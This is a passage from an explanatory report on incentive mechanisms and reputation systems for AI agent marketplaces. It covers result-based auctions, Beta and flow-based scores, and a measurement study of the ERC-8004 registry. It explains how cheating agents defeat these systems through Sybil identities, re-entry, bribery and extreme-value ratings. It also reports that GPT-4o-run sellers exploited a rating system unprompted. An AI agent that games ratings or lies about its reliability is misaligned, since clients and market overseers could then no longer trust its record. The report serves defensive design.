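The winner must also be able to pay any penalty it owes. If B could lose no more than $5, it would earn $2.50 on average by lying. The usual remedy is a deposit. *Agent Contracts* (2026) points out that language-model agents typically exist for one task and then disappear. Fining the agent itself is therefore pointless, and an owner has to be liable for the debt. Chen and colleagues have each seller keep a reserve to cover such debts.

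The incentive guarantee holds only if nobody outside the auction rewards failure. Suppose that, in the example, a competitor of the delegator offers B $90 if the job fails. B claims a 95% chance of success, wins, does no work, pays the $70 fine and keeps $20. An honest bid would have earned it nothing, because A would have won. The loss bound still holds, since the delegator collects the $70, but only if B actually pays and the failure does no other damage. Theft is worse because it doesn't trigger the fine. If B could sell the client's data for $35, that would more than cover the $30 it expects to lose by lying, and A could sell the same data without having lied about anything. Porter and colleagues leave malicious agents to future work and say that even modelling them is a major challenge, since their presence also changes what rational bidders do.

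The auction depends on bidders not colluding. If A persuades B to stay away, *S* falls from $40 to zero, so A receives $100 on success and pays nothing on failure. A's expected profit rises from $30 to $70, and the delegator's gain disappears. An owner who secretly controls both agents can get the same result by keeping B out of the auction.

Finally, failure must cost the delegator no more than the value of the task. Suppose a botched job also does $500 of damage. The delegator collects the $40 fine and is still $460 worse off. In principle, the auction can count the damage as part of the outcome. A's expected surplus is then $20 and B's is −$210, so only A is worth hiring, and it would receive $100 on success and pay $500 on failure. The theorem then holds again, but A must risk $500 on a job from which it expects to make $20.

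### Jobs made of several pieces

Google DeepMind's proposal would split a job into pieces that are often useless alone. For example, the importer's past harvest figures are of little use without the program that analyses them, and vice versa. Porter and colleagues prove that when pieces depend on each other like this, no mechanism can keep all four properties.

In their example, a task has two pieces that are worth $3 together and nothing apart. Only one agent can do each piece, at no cost to itself. The delegator would get nothing without either agent, so each can claim to contribute the full $3, and the auction pays out $6 for work worth $3. The auction keeps its other three properties if the delegator is willing to run at a loss, which a government might accept but a coffee importer wouldn't.

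Pieces that must be done in order cause a different difficulty, because an agent that has to wait for another can't tell what its own bid is worth unless it knows how reliable the other is. Here too, the four properties can't all hold. If the pieces are also worth more together than apart, no mechanism can at once allocate work efficiently, protect honest bidders from expected losses and make honesty the best choice whatever the others do. Porter and colleagues offer a weaker version in which honesty is best provided that everyone else is honest. In their example of a two-step delivery, the second carrier receives $18 if both steps succeed and pays $2 otherwise, even if the first carrier lost the parcel. If the first carrier had lied about its reliability and was certain to fail, the second would lose $2 every time.

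Much of this goes away if the delegator can verify what the work cost. It can then reimburse those costs and give each agent a small share of the surplus, so the delegator keeps nearly all of the gain and losses stay small. But smaller fines deter less. With a 1% share in the example above, A would earn only $1 more by succeeding than by failing, so an outsider could bribe A to fail for a little over $1. Costs are also hard to verify when agents bill by computation.

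### Asking other agents who is reliable

In Ramchurn and colleagues' example, PoorRender sincerely thinks its images are good enough for a feature film, but the film company disagrees. A mechanism that relies on PoorRender's view of itself will go wrong even if PoorRender reports that view truthfully. Ramchurn and colleagues therefore have every agent report its estimate of every agent's chance of success, including its own. The delegator combines the reports, for instance as a weighted average, and hires the agent with the highest expected surplus.

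This gives bidders a new reason to lie. Suppose two agents, C and D, can do a $100 task at no cost. C reports a 60% chance of success for itself and 100% for D, while D reports 80% for C and 60% for itself. The averages are 70% for C and 80% for D, so D should win. But if C reports that D has no chance, D's average drops to 30% and C wins. Ignoring the winner's reports when setting its payment doesn't help. The charge *S* would then be $60, based on D's estimate of its own chance, and C would expect to make $10 by lying about D.

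The solution is to pay the losers as well. C receives the same amount if the task succeeds, and owes the same amount if it fails, whether C or D does the work, so C wants the more reliable agent to win, even if that is D. With a charge of $60, each agent receives $40 on success and pays $60 on failure. Ramchurn and colleagues prove that honest reporting is then the best course, that the task goes to the right agent, and that the charge can be set so that every agent is willing to take part. This assumes that each agent takes the others' reports as true when it works out its own prospects. Otherwise, honesty is best only if the others are honest too.

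The arrangement is awkward in practice, since D would owe $60 because C had failed. It can also be expensive. If some agents may have a success rate as low as 30%, the charge has to fall to $30 to keep them in the auction. The delegator could then expect to pay $100 in total for an 80% chance of success, which is worth $80 to it. A higher charge would save money but drive away agents with low success rates, which may be what the delegator wants.

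Ramchurn and colleagues hold that their result doesn't depend on how the delegator combines the reports. But in *Efficient Task Collaboration with Execution Uncertainty*, Zhao, Ramchurn and Jennings (2015) find that payment by result with shared opinions is truthful if and only if the combination is multilinear, which means that the combined value changes in proportion to the change in any one report when the others stay fixed. A weighted average meets this condition, but taking the most pessimistic report, which a cautious delegator might prefer, does not.

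The experiments in the paper by Ramchurn and colleagues measure computing time, not fraud or failure. With 20 delegators and 15 sub-agents, finding the best allocation took up to 34 seconds for five tasks, 40 minutes for eight and three days for ten, on a computer of the time. Calculating the payments requires solving the allocation problem several times. An importer with one job would not notice the delay, but a busy marketplace would need an approximation, and approximate allocations can invalidate the proof of honesty.

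Dash, Ramchurn and Jennings (2004), in *Trust-Based Mechanism Design*, simulated the choice of agents over repeated rounds, using an earlier mechanism. In the long run it always picked the most successful and cheapest agents, and it chose better than comparable methods when some reports were biased. Ramchurn and colleagues later concluded that this mechanism gave agents strong incentives to overstate their chances of success. The proofs for their own mechanism cover a single round, and they warn that repeated rounds allow new strategies. For example, an agent could accept early losses to spread damaging reports about its rivals, then recover the money once it had no competitors.

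## Reputation scores among software agents, and how cheats beat them

The auctions that Porter, Ramchurn and their colleagues designed make a contractor pay when a job fails, so they work only if contractors have money to lose. With a reputation score, a contractor risks losing business instead of paying a fine. Reputation scores work fairly well against agents that cheat at random, but much less well against agents that choose when to cheat and under which name. *Smart Cheaters Do Prosper* (Kerr and Cohen, 2009) tested five reputation systems against simulated sellers that planned their cheating, and the cheaters did better than honest sellers under every system.

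### Turning past jobs into a number

The Beta reputation score, which dates from 2002, counts an agent's past successes (*s*) and failures (*f*). The score is

(*s* + 1) / (*s* + *f* + 2).

A new agent scores 1/2, and one success raises it to 2/3. Nine successes in ten jobs give 0.83, while 90 in 100 give 0.89, because a longer record is stronger evidence. If a client starts out thinking that every success rate from 0 to 1 is equally likely, the score is the probability it should assign to the next job going well. This assumes that each job succeeds independently with the same probability, which isn't true of an agent that decides job by job whether to cheat.

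The starting score is a design choice. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (2026) uses Beta scores for AI agents that report on one another and starts each agent at 2/3, so that one false report lowers a new agent's score to 1/2. A higher starting score helps honest newcomers, but it gives cheats more reason to take a new identity.

Clients can pool their counts, but some of them may lie. In TRAVOS, a model from 2006, each client relies on its own experience and asks others only if it has too little. Suppose a client wants to be 95% sure that its estimate is within 0.2 of an agent's true success rate. After three successes and no failures, the estimate is 0.8, but the client is only 87% sure, so it asks other clients. After eight successes and no failures, it is 96% sure and no longer needs to ask. When a client does ask, it discounts each report according to how accurate that reporter's earlier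 information was.

EigenTrust, a system for file-sharing networks, passes trust along links. Each agent divides its trust among the agents that have served it well, and an agent's score is the trust it receives, weighted by the scores of those who give it:

*score of j* = sum over all *i* of (*score of i* × *share of i's trust that goes to j*).

Each score depends on the others, so the calculation starts with equal scores and repeatedly updates them until they settle. Suppose agent A splits its trust equally between B and C, B gives all its trust to C, and C gives all its trust to A. From one third each, the scores settle at 0.4 for A, 0.2 for B and 0.4 for C. A and B each receive trust from only one agent, but A scores twice as high because it gets all of C's trust, while B gets half of A's.

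Xia and Wang (2026), in *When Should Agent Trust Be Conditional?*, note that PageRank uses the same method to rank web pages. The method's obvious weakness is that a ring of cheats who trust only each other would keep any trust that reached them. EigenTrust therefore relies on a few pre-trusted agents, as Stannat, Ileri and colleagues point out, and somebody has to choose them.

### One theft after 98 honest jobs

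Suppose a data agent does 98 jobs honestly at $5 each. Its Beta score is 99/100, or 0.99. It then takes $500 in advance for a larger set of figures and delivers nothing. It has now stolen more than it earned from all its honest work, but its score falls only to 99/101, or about 0.98, so the next client sees a nearly perfect record.

The obvious fix is to weight each job by its value. If every $5 counts as one job, the theft counts as 100 failures and the score drops to 99/200, or just under 0.5. Weighting also exposes an agent that steals regularly. If an agent does nineteen $5 jobs honestly for every $100 job it steals, it can keep an unweighted score of about 0.95 forever, though more than half its income is stolen. Its weighted score would settle at about 0.49.

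But weighting by price doesn't protect the $500 client, who still saw a score of 0.99 before paying. It also doesn't stop the agent from keeping the $500 and returning under a new name with a newcomer's score of 0.5. Price is also a poor measure of harm, since a $5 program can contain a backdoor. And if an agent can pay itself from another account, weighting makes its record easier to fake, because one sham sale for $490 now counts as much as 98 real $5 sales.

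A good record in one kind of work can similarly mislead clients about an agent's ability in another. Xia and Wang studied scores that rate each skill separately but are partly based on evidence from related skills when an agent has done few jobs of the right kind. They found that an agent with a perfect record in an easy skill could win jobs that required a different skill, even with no record in that skill. The average gap in true competence between the chosen agents and the best available ones rose from 0 to 0.94, on a scale from 0 to 1.

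Nobody lied in this attack, so checking the records wouldn't have stopped it. Giving borrowed evidence less weight doesn't help either, because the score is a weighted average. If all of an agent's evidence is borrowed, the weight cancels out and the evidence counts in full. Xia and Wang's best defence is to refuse to borrow evidence for an agent with no direct record in the skill, which makes the attack harder but doesn't prevent it.

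### Sellers with a plan

Kerr and Cohen simulated a marketplace with 100 buyers and 750 sellers for 1,000 days. Of the sellers, 250 were honest, 250 cheated at random on half their sales, and 250 used the attack being tested. Each seller could supply up to ten of the 1,000 products, most of them cheap, and all sellers charged the same price for the same product. Honest sellers kept a quarter of the price as profit. Cheats kept the full price because they sent nothing, so they needed only a little over a quarter of an honest seller's sales to earn more.

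A buyer had to wait 14 days after paying to learn whether the seller had cheated. The conditions otherwise favoured the reputation systems, because buyers always reported truthfully and could see every other buyer's reports.

Besides Beta scores and TRAVOS, Kerr and Cohen tested three other systems. In Tran and Cohen's system, buyers learn only from their own purchases. In Yu and Singh's system, buyers with too little experience ask their neighbours, and the calculation keeps ignorance about a seller separate from evidence that it cheats. In Basic Trunits, an earlier design by Kerr and Cohen, a seller needs enough units of trust to make a sale. The market operator locks up some of the seller's units for each sale, more for a bigger one. The seller gets them back with extra if it is honest and loses them if it cheats.

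The table shows the average cheat's profit over the last 500 days as a percentage of the average honest seller's. A figure above 100 means cheating was more profitable.

| What the cheats did | Tran and Cohen | Beta | TRAVOS | Yu and Singh | Basic Trunits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheated at random on half their sales | 122 | 63 | 58 | 82 | 0 |
| Sold through many accounts but honoured every sale ("proliferation") | 332 | 307 | 318 | 492 | 521 |
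| Were honest for 45 days, cheated for 15, then changed accounts ("reputation lag") | 139 | 59 | 74 | 270 | 101 |
| Never delivered, and kept opening new accounts ("re-entry") | 5,573 | 229 | 310 | 263 | 292 |
| Were honest on small sales and cheated on large ones ("value imbalance") | 146 | 126 | 225 | 200 | 35 |
| Used all these planned attacks at once, except proliferation | 6,765 | 288 | 613 | 723 | 578 |

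The most worrying result concerns sellers who re-entered under new accounts, because they never delivered anything and still made more than twice an honest seller's profit under every system. Buyers preferred an unknown seller to a known cheat, so opening a new account was always worthwhile. The cheats also advertised every product, including ones they couldn't supply. This crowded out the honest sellers, so buyers rarely found an honest seller to return to.

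Sellers can also gain trade by proliferation, which means making offers through many accounts. If an honest seller makes one offer and an equally rated rival makes nine, a buyer choosing at random will pick the rival nine times in ten. Kerr and Cohen's proliferating sellers didn't defraud anyone, but they took most of the trade from sellers with one account.

Weighting by value in Basic Trunits held value-imbalance cheats to 35% of an honest seller's profit. But cheats who re-entered as new sellers still made 292% of an honest seller's profit, because new sellers started with a stock of trust they had not earned.

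TRAVOS did worse than the plain Beta score against every planned attack, even though it filters reports more carefully. All the reports were true, so discounting them only slowed buyers down. TRAVOS buyers also ignored others' reports once they had enough experience of a seller, so they missed warnings that the seller had begun to cheat. If some reporters were dishonest, TRAVOS might well do better than the Beta score.

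The cheats ran different attacks through different accounts and lost nothing when an attack failed, so they didn't need to know which system they faced.

The exact percentages depend on the set-up. Two thirds of the sellers were cheats of some kind, accounts were free, and each figure comes from a single run, though Kerr and Cohen say results varied little between runs. They also guessed at the attacks' settings, so a cheat that tuned them could do better. A low figure, such as Beta's 59% against reputation lag, therefore shows only that one version of the attack failed, not that the system is safe.

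Real sellers behave like this to some extent. Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, cite a finding that negative feedback on eBay sellers rises by 44% before they leave the site. They also report that simulated sellers run by GPT-4o exploited weaknesses in a rating system without being scripted to do so.

### Later defences

Salehi-Abari and White (2010) studied agents that alternate between honest and dishonest phases. They proved that a cheat can always find a cycle length that lets it exploit four types of reputation model indefinitely, including Yu and Singh's and models based on probability. No single fixed cycle can exploit a fifth model, AER, forever, and the number of honest acts needed to regain a given level of trust in AER rises with every cycle. But the proof doesn't rule out a cheat that keeps changing its cycle, and the rising requirement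 does little to deter one that can change its name. *Attacks and vulnerabilities of trust and reputation models* (Such, 2013) still listed identity change among the weaknesses of reputation models.

*Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* (Christiano, 2014) proves a stronger guarantee, that honest users can interact reliably while the protocol limits the damage from each malicious one. But the limit applies to each identity, and Christiano acknowledges that it doesn't discourage Sybil attacks. If each identity can do $5 of damage before the protocol shuts it out, an attacker with a thousand identities can do $5,000.

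### Why honest newcomers pay for free identities

A market could make it less profitable for cheats to return under new identities by treating unknown agents as badly as known cheats, but honest newcomers would suffer too. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 1999) proved that some of this unfairness is unavoidable when new identities are free.

In their model, players meet in random pairs each round and choose whether to cooperate or cheat. Two cooperators earn 1 each, and two cheats earn nothing. If only one player cheats, the cheat earns 2 and the victim loses 1. After each round, newcomers replace a fraction α of the players. Everyone can see the full history of every name, but anyone can take a new name for free. Either a few players are malicious, or players occasionally cheat by mistake.

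If names were permanent, players could keep nearly everyone cooperating by cheating anyone who broke the rules in the previous round and cooperating with everyone else. Average earnings would be close to the maximum of 1 per round. When new names are free, a player can cheat and come back as a newcomer. In Friedman and Resnick's solution, newcomers "pay their dues" by cooperating even though established players cheat them some of the time.

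Suppose a tenth of the players leave each round. Cheating another established player brings an extra 1 now, so returning as a newcomer must cost at least that much on average. This requires established players to cheat about 58% of the newcomers they meet. Average earnings per round then come to

1 − α/(2 − α) = 1 − 0.1/1.9 ≈ 0.95.

The market loses only about 5%, but newcomers bear the cost.

Friedman and Resnick's main theorem is that no other stable arrangement does noticeably better, provided that fewer than 30% of players leave each round, mistakes are rare, and the population is large enough that somebody makes a mistake in nearly every round. The proof starts from the requirement that established players earn enough more than newcomers to outweigh the gain from cheating once and starting again. The least wasteful way to create that gap is to let established players cheat newcomers,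 because the established players gain part of what the newcomers lose. Distrusting newcomers only after someone has cheated avoids almost none of the waste, since someone has nearly always cheated in a large market.

This counts against one part of Google DeepMind's proposal, which would start unknown agents on small jobs. Friedman and Resnick point out that small starting stakes are less efficient than dues, because nobody gains what newcomers lose by trading less. An introductory discount would be closer to their solution. If a new research agent charged $20 for its first $40 briefing, the importer would gain what the agent gave up. But small jobs also limit what a hostile newcomer can steal, and that benefit counts for almost nothing in a model where malicious players are very rare.

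An entry fee would deter returning cheats without mistreating anyone, but the same fee has to work for both rich and poor players. Suppose rich players mind a fee only a hundredth as much as poor ones do. With the numbers above, the fee would have to be about 111 to deter rich cheats, but a poor player expects to earn only 10 during its time in the market.

Friedman and Resnick prefer a system in which an intermediary issues each participant one name per market. Cryptography can prevent even the intermediary from learning which name belongs to whom. Clients can then treat newcomers well if they have such a name, and distrust anyone without one, which restores almost full cooperation in the model. With AI agents, the hard part is deciding who counts as one participant, because an honest company may run thousands of agents and a cheat may borrow other people's identities.

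The theorem assumes that the public history is accurate and that a good reputation doesn't change the size of the jobs. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) drops the second assumption for AI agents, because a better reputation attracts more business and so gives the agent more to steal.

### Which scores can resist Sybil identities

Free identities also let a cheat run many at once and have them praise each other. If every report counts equally, 98 fake clients can give a brand-new agent a Beta score of 0.99. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) found feedback from such identities in a live registry of AI agents. According to a summary in *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026), the computer scientist John Douceur showed that, under realistic assumptions, a system can't keep Sybil identities out unless a central authority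 vouches for everyone. The alternative is to let them in and find a score they can't raise.

Cheng and Friedman (2005), in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms*, proved that no symmetric score is sybilproof, except the useless one that rates everybody the same. Traupman explains that a score is symmetric if it depends only on the pattern of links between agents, so relabelling them doesn't change it. The Beta score is symmetric if it counts everyone's reports equally, and so is EigenTrust without its pre-trusted agents.

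The proof works by copying the whole market. Suppose a low-rated cheat in a market of 100 agents creates 100 fake agents and links them to each other in the same way as the real ones. The real and fake halves now have the same pattern of links, so a symmetric score must rate each fake the same as its original. One fake copies the top-rated agent, so the cheat now controls an agent tied for first place. To do this, the cheat must be able to see the whole network and create identities and links freely.

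A score can avoid this problem by starting from an agent that the cheat can't replace with a copy, such as the client itself. Cheng and Friedman showed that some scores of this kind are Sybil-proof. These scores add up the value of the paths of trust that lead from the client to the candidate. Making a path longer or splitting it into several must not add value.

One such score is the largest amount of trust that can flow from the client to the candidate. Suppose the importer's assistant trusts two agents, which trust a candidate up to 3 and 2 respectively. The candidate can score at most 5. It can invent a thousand identities that trust each other without limit, but any trust that reaches them must pass through the same two links, so none can score more than 5.

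The theorem limits how high any one fake can score, but not how many fakes can reach that score, so all thousand could score 5 and each could cheat a different client. Nasrulin, Ishmaev and Pouwelse (2022) show that, under their own definition of a Sybil attack, scores based on maximum flow remain vulnerable, as does a version of PageRank that starts from the client. Stannat and colleagues propose stricter requirements than Cheng and Friedman's. *AgentValve* (2026) uses a trust network to limit payments directly instead of producing a score.

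### A flow-based score for AI agents

*Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to real purchases by AI agents. Its data cover 66 million payments made through x402 over 157 days, worth $6.1 million in total, with a median payment of one cent. The scores need no reviews. To rate a provider for a particular buyer, the method starts with the providers that the buyer already pays, finds other buyers that pay them, and tracks where else those buyers spend money. Larger payments can carry more trust.

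A cheat can create fake buyers that pay its own provider, losing only transaction fees. But these fakes don't raise its rating until they also pay a provider that the real buyer uses. Ramji and colleagues prove that a cheat that spends *m* dollars on such providers can't raise its rating above *m*, however many identities it creates, because all the trust that reaches the cheat has to pass through those payments. The proof assumes that the cheat controls none of the buyer's existing providers and that no honest buyer has ever paid the cheat.

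They then tested the scores on the 813 buyers that later hired an established provider they hadn't used before. For each score, the table shows how often it ranked that provider first and how much a cheat would have to spend to rank high with all 813 buyers.

| Score based on | Actual choice ranked first | Cost of first place | Cost of a place in the top 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total use | 3.7% | $217,539 | $310 |
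| Spending by similar buyers | 12.1% | $0.02 | $0.02 |
| Number of similar buyers | 23.2% | $358 | $50 |
| Anduin's best flow method | 22.8% | $8,259 | $554 |

Anduin's method is about as accurate as counting similar buyers, but reaching first place costs a cheat 23 times as much under Anduin's method. Ranking by total use looks safest in the third column only because overtaking the most popular provider would take 12.8 million fake payments. Getting into the top 25 is cheaper under total use than under Anduin's method.

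These costs are still low for a determined thief. Reaching first place with all 813 buyers costs an average of about $10 per buyer. The biggest buyer spent $12,612 in 90 days, and a cheat could reach the top of its list for $291. The net cost may be lower, since the cheat receives real services for the money it pays to honest providers.

Newcomers also face a version of Friedman and Resnick's dues here. A new provider has no rating until a similar buyer hires it, and a buyer with no past payments gets no ratings.

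The test also measures which provider a buyer chose next, not whether the provider did good work. Under Anduin, the data agent that did 98 honest jobs and then stole $500 would keep its rating. The theft could even raise it, because the payment record shows that a client paid the agent $500 but not that the agent delivered nothing.

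## A public reputation registry for AI agents, measured in its first months

Anduin's scores use only payment records, but ERC-8004, a standard for recording AI agents on Ethereum and compatible blockchains, collects public feedback. Since January 2026 anyone has been able to register an agent, and almost anyone can rate one. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, by Xihan Xiong and colleagues, studied the registry's first three and a half months and concluded that delegators can't yet use the ratings to decide whom to trust. Most ratings came from groups of accounts that shared a funding source, and a single rating, costing between a quarter of a cent and six cents, was typically enough to raise an agent's average to 90 out of 100.

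### What the three registries record

People from the crypto wallet company MetaMask, the Ethereum Foundation, Google and the crypto exchange Coinbase proposed the ERC-8004 standard in August 2025, according to *What is ERC-8004?* (Singh, 2026). A2A and x402 are designed for delegators that have already decided whom to hire. ERC-8004 is meant to help with that decision through three registries.

The Identity Registry gives each agent a number and a digital token that belongs to the agent's owner. The token points to a file that describes the agent and lists the addresses where others can reach it. An owner can sell the token, and the agent's reputation goes with it, so a dishonest buyer can get a good record without earning it.

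Each feedback record in the Reputation Registry contains the agent's number, the reviewer's account, a numerical value and up to two tags identifying what the value measures. SATI's *Agent Reputation Guide* lists examples from the standard, including a quality rating of 87 out of 100, an uptime of 99.77% and revenues of $560. A reviewer may attach a file with further details, such as the task and proof of payment, and can later revoke the feedback, which marks the record as revoked but doesn't delete it. An agent's owner and authorised operators can't rate the agent, but any other account can, even if it has never dealt with the agent.

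The Validation Registry is for independent checks of individual pieces of work. An agent would name a validator, which would return a score from 0 to 100. The validator might rerun the task with its own money at stake, confirm that the agent ran on secure hardware, or check a cryptographic proof.

The standard deliberately has no official reputation score. Its summary function averages the feedback from the reviewers the caller lists, so the coffee importer's assistant would have to choose which reviewers to include. The designers expect other companies to build services that rate the reviewers. An earlier draft, Ethereum's *ERC-8004*, acknowledges that Sybil attacks can still inflate the reputations of fake agents.

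That draft had two protections that the deployed version lacks. It limited scores to between 0 and 100, and it required an agent to authorise each client before the client could leave feedback. Authorisation would have stopped rivals from wrecking an agent's score by leaving feedback without its permission. But a dishonest agent could still have authorised its own fake clients to praise it and withheld authorisation from real ones.

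### Many registrations, few working agents

Xiong and colleagues collected every registration and feedback record up to 13 May 2026 on the three blockchains with the most activity, Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base. They found 173,473 agents and 155,300 feedback records. Only 3% of the agents on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base had a valid registration file that declared at least one service. The share with a working service could be lower, because a file can declare a service that doesn't run.

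The rest were mostly empty or copied. On Ethereum, 53% of agents had no file, as did 37% on Base. BNB Smart Chain had many more valid files, but 49,187 agents, nearly all of them on that chain, used the same template describing a "multi-chain trading agent".

An empty registration isn't necessarily dishonest. An owner may reserve an identity before building the agent, and some platforms register identities in bulk for their users. One account on Base, associated with the platform Nookplot, received 6,975 identities and transferred 6,909 of them to separate accounts. Even so, a delegator searching the registry has to discard most of the registrations it finds.

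Other studies found similar results. *From Agent Identity to Agent Economy*, by Mafrur and Khusumanegara, found many registrations but little operation behind them, according to *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026). *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?*, a forum analysis by OB-David of Ethereum data up to 9 June 2026, found that 95% of agents had no recorded clients and that agents rarely rated one another. Agents do most of their work off the blockchain, so some of the 95% may have had clients that never left feedback. OB-David thinks this undercount is especially large on Ethereum because of its high fees.

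### Four conditions for a usable score

Xiong and colleagues set four conditions that a score must meet before a delegator can trust it. The feedback values behind it must measure the same thing on the same scale. A few hostile reviewers must not be able to move it as far as they like. Each record must reflect a real interaction. Manipulating the score must cost more than the manipulator can gain. They found that the plain average of all feedback fails all four. The standard's designers warn against using that average, but the reviewer-rating services that were supposed to replace it have yet to emerge, and the filters that the standard provides don't solve the problem.

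The simplest problem is that reviewers use different scales. The average of the three example values above is about 249, which is meaningless. A delegator can restrict the average to one tag, but reviewers use the same tag differently. Of the 19 values tagged "review" on Ethereum, half were 4 or lower and a quarter were 86 or higher, apparently because some reviewers scored out of 5 and others out of 100.

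The average is also easy to move because the registry accepts values of up to 10³⁸, positive or negative. If an agent has *n* ratings with an average of *m*, one further rating of

(*n* + 1) × *t* − *n* × *m*

changes the average to any target *t*. Suppose a research agent has nine ratings that average 80. A single rating of 10 × 95 − 9 × 80 = 230 raises its average to 95, and a rating of −520 lowers it to 20. Honest reviews offer little protection, because an attacker can always choose a more extreme value. The most-reviewed agent in the data had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and one rating of about −155,000 would bring it down to zero.

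Limiting values to between 0 and 100 would make this attack harder, but it would still be cheap. The research agent would need 27 extra ratings of 100 to reach 95, which would cost about 7 cents in fees on Base. Most agents have far fewer reviews than the one with 1,552, so an attacker would need few ratings even with this limit. One rating of 100 can raise the median agent's average to 90. The median fee for that rating was 5.5 cents on Ethereum, 0.42 cents on BNB Smart Chain and 0.27 cents on Base.

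Xiong and colleagues compare the fee on Base with the x402 payments they could trace to individual agents there. Among agents with any such payments, the median total was $0.70, or 259 times the fee. An agent's income is only a rough guide to what a manipulator could gain, since a fake reputation might attract no customers or win a single $500 order, but the comparison does show that fees alone won't deter manipulators. The study didn't measure how often clients hired a bad agent because of a false score.

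Almost no feedback came with evidence of a real interaction. Among records whose attached file could be read, 95.4% on Ethereum, 98.7% on Base and all on BNB Smart Chain cited neither a payment nor a task. Reviewers might have been genuine clients who left out the evidence, so Xiong and colleagues also checked whether each reviewer on Base had ever made a payment of the kind x402 uses. Only 6.2% had, and they wrote 5.1% of the feedback. The check counts a payment to any agent, so even these reviewers may not have paid the agent they reviewed. It also misses genuine clients who used a free agent or paid by another method.

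### Reviewers with a common source of money

Xiong and colleagues looked for Sybil identities by tracing where each reviewer's money came from. An account needs some of the blockchain's own currency to pay fees, and the ledger shows which account first sent it some. If one account provided the first funds for several reviewers, the method treats them as a group that may be acting together. If A funded B and B funded C, then B and C both belong to A's group, even if the payments were on different blockchains.

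| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Feedback records | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Agents with feedback | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
| Share of reviewers flagged | 73.6% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Share of feedback from flagged reviewers | 37.3% | 95.7% | 94.7% |
| Share of rated agents with no feedback once it is removed | 15.5% | 72.3% | 89.4% |

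The method can flag honest reviewers. A crypto exchange may send withdrawals to thousands of customers from one account, so two strangers who bought their currency at the same exchange could appear to be a group. The method would also flag a company that funds a separate account for each of its buying agents, though each agent might be a real client. Xiong and colleagues ignore funding that comes from smart contracts, but they don't describe any exception for exchanges or estimate how many flagged reviewers were honest.

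Cheats can also escape the method by funding each account from a different source. They can use a smart contract too, because the basic funding test doesn't count links through contracts. On Base, one operator used a contract to fund 80 accounts, each of which gave a score of 100 to ten agents. All but one of the accounts then became inactive. Xiong and colleagues found this group by tracing the transactions behind the contract.

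The evidence of coordination is strongest on BNB Smart Chain. One funder financed 20 reviewer accounts, which posted 21,863 records about 312 agents, roughly three quarters of all feedback on the chain. They posted 6,295 of these in a single day, and 73% of their scores were exactly 70. Ordinary customers don't behave like this, though an automated testing service might. Even if its reviews are honest, 20 accounts under one operator shouldn't count as 20 independent opinions.

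The case is weaker on Ethereum. Flagged reviewers there wrote about 2.5 records each, while the others wrote about 12. Disposable accounts could produce that pattern, but so could ordinary customers who happened to use the same exchange. In a breakdown with slightly different totals, 81% of Ethereum agents with a valid file and a declared service had feedback from flagged reviewers, a higher share than for any other kind of agent. Xiong and colleagues take this as a sign that attackers target the agents most likely to be hired, but those agents are also the most likely to have real customers.

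The flagged feedback didn't always help the agents it rated. Xiong and colleagues compared scores with and without the flagged records for agents that had both flagged and unflagged feedback. On Ethereum, the flagged records raised the median agent's score by 7 points, but on BNB Smart Chain and Base they lowered it by 10.3 and 9 points. Lower scores are odd if the purpose was self-praise, so some groups may have been attacking rivals or filling the registry with automated scores on a different scale.

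Proof of payment didn't separate real clients from suspected fakes either. On Base, 92.6% of the records that claimed to have it came from flagged reviewers, the same share as among records without any evidence. Xiong and colleagues note that reviewers can enter anything in the payment field because nobody has to verify it. But 669 of the records included a code that matched a real payment, and in all but one case the money went into an escrow account shared by every job on a single marketplace. Either cheats were paying one another through the marketplace, or the funding test flagged genuine customers. The payment data can't show which, because a deposit into the shared account doesn't identify the agent it was for.

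### Repairs, and what they would leave

Xiong and colleagues recommend that the next version of the standard give each tag a fixed unit and range. They also recommend replacing the plain average with a median, or with an average that ignores extreme values, and capping each reviewer's contribution. One reviewer on Base had rated the same agent 1,181 times. These changes would protect an agent with 1,552 honest reviews from a single absurd rating, but would do much less for an agent with four. If those four were all 60, five fake ratings of 100 would raise the median to 100 and cost about 1.4 cents in fees on Base.

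Another proposal would require each record to refer to a real payment or an independently checked task. A cheat could still pay itself from a second account, though that alone wouldn't raise its rating under Anduin.

Xiong and colleagues also want influence over a score to cost more as the value at stake rises. A reviewer might put up a deposit and forfeit it after losing a dispute, or its opinion might carry more weight if it had paid more. The deposit works only if someone can recognise a false review, which is difficult for credence services. A client who praises a careless coffee briefing may be a fake, or may be honest and not have noticed the mistakes.

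One proposal is a default filter that limits the combined influence of accounts with the same funder. This would have greatly reduced the influence of the 20 reviewers on BNB Smart Chain. It would also limit the influence of honest customers who fund their accounts through a large exchange. Making an exception for them would let cheats avoid the filter by using the same exchange. The simplest proposal, which also seems the easiest to adopt, is a standard test of whether an agent is live, so that search tools can hide empty registrations. The test would not filter out working agents that cheat.

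Xiong and colleagues sent their findings to the Ethereum team behind the standard and, after receiving its comments, revised the paper to explain that the open-ended values are intentional and that the designers expected others to filter the feedback. Singh, writing for the blockchain infrastructure company Alchemy, similarly argues that the standard is meant to put signals about agents into a shared public format and doesn't guarantee that they are genuine. That defence is reasonable, but it doesn't help a delegator who has to choose an agent today. A few services calculate their own scores. Helixa, for example, ignores the plain average and gives agents on Base a "Cred Score" from 0 to 100, though this protects only the delegators that use it.

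Independent checks would be a better basis for trust than anonymous opinions, but the Validation Registry wasn't ready. In April 2026 it ran only on test networks, according to Quicknode's *Contract addresses + ABIs* (2026), while a working group was still deciding how secure hardware should confirm what an agent had run. In September it was still missing from the official deployment, and Singh reports that the designers had withdrawn it to rework it. Developers who wanted validation had to arrange it with individual providers.

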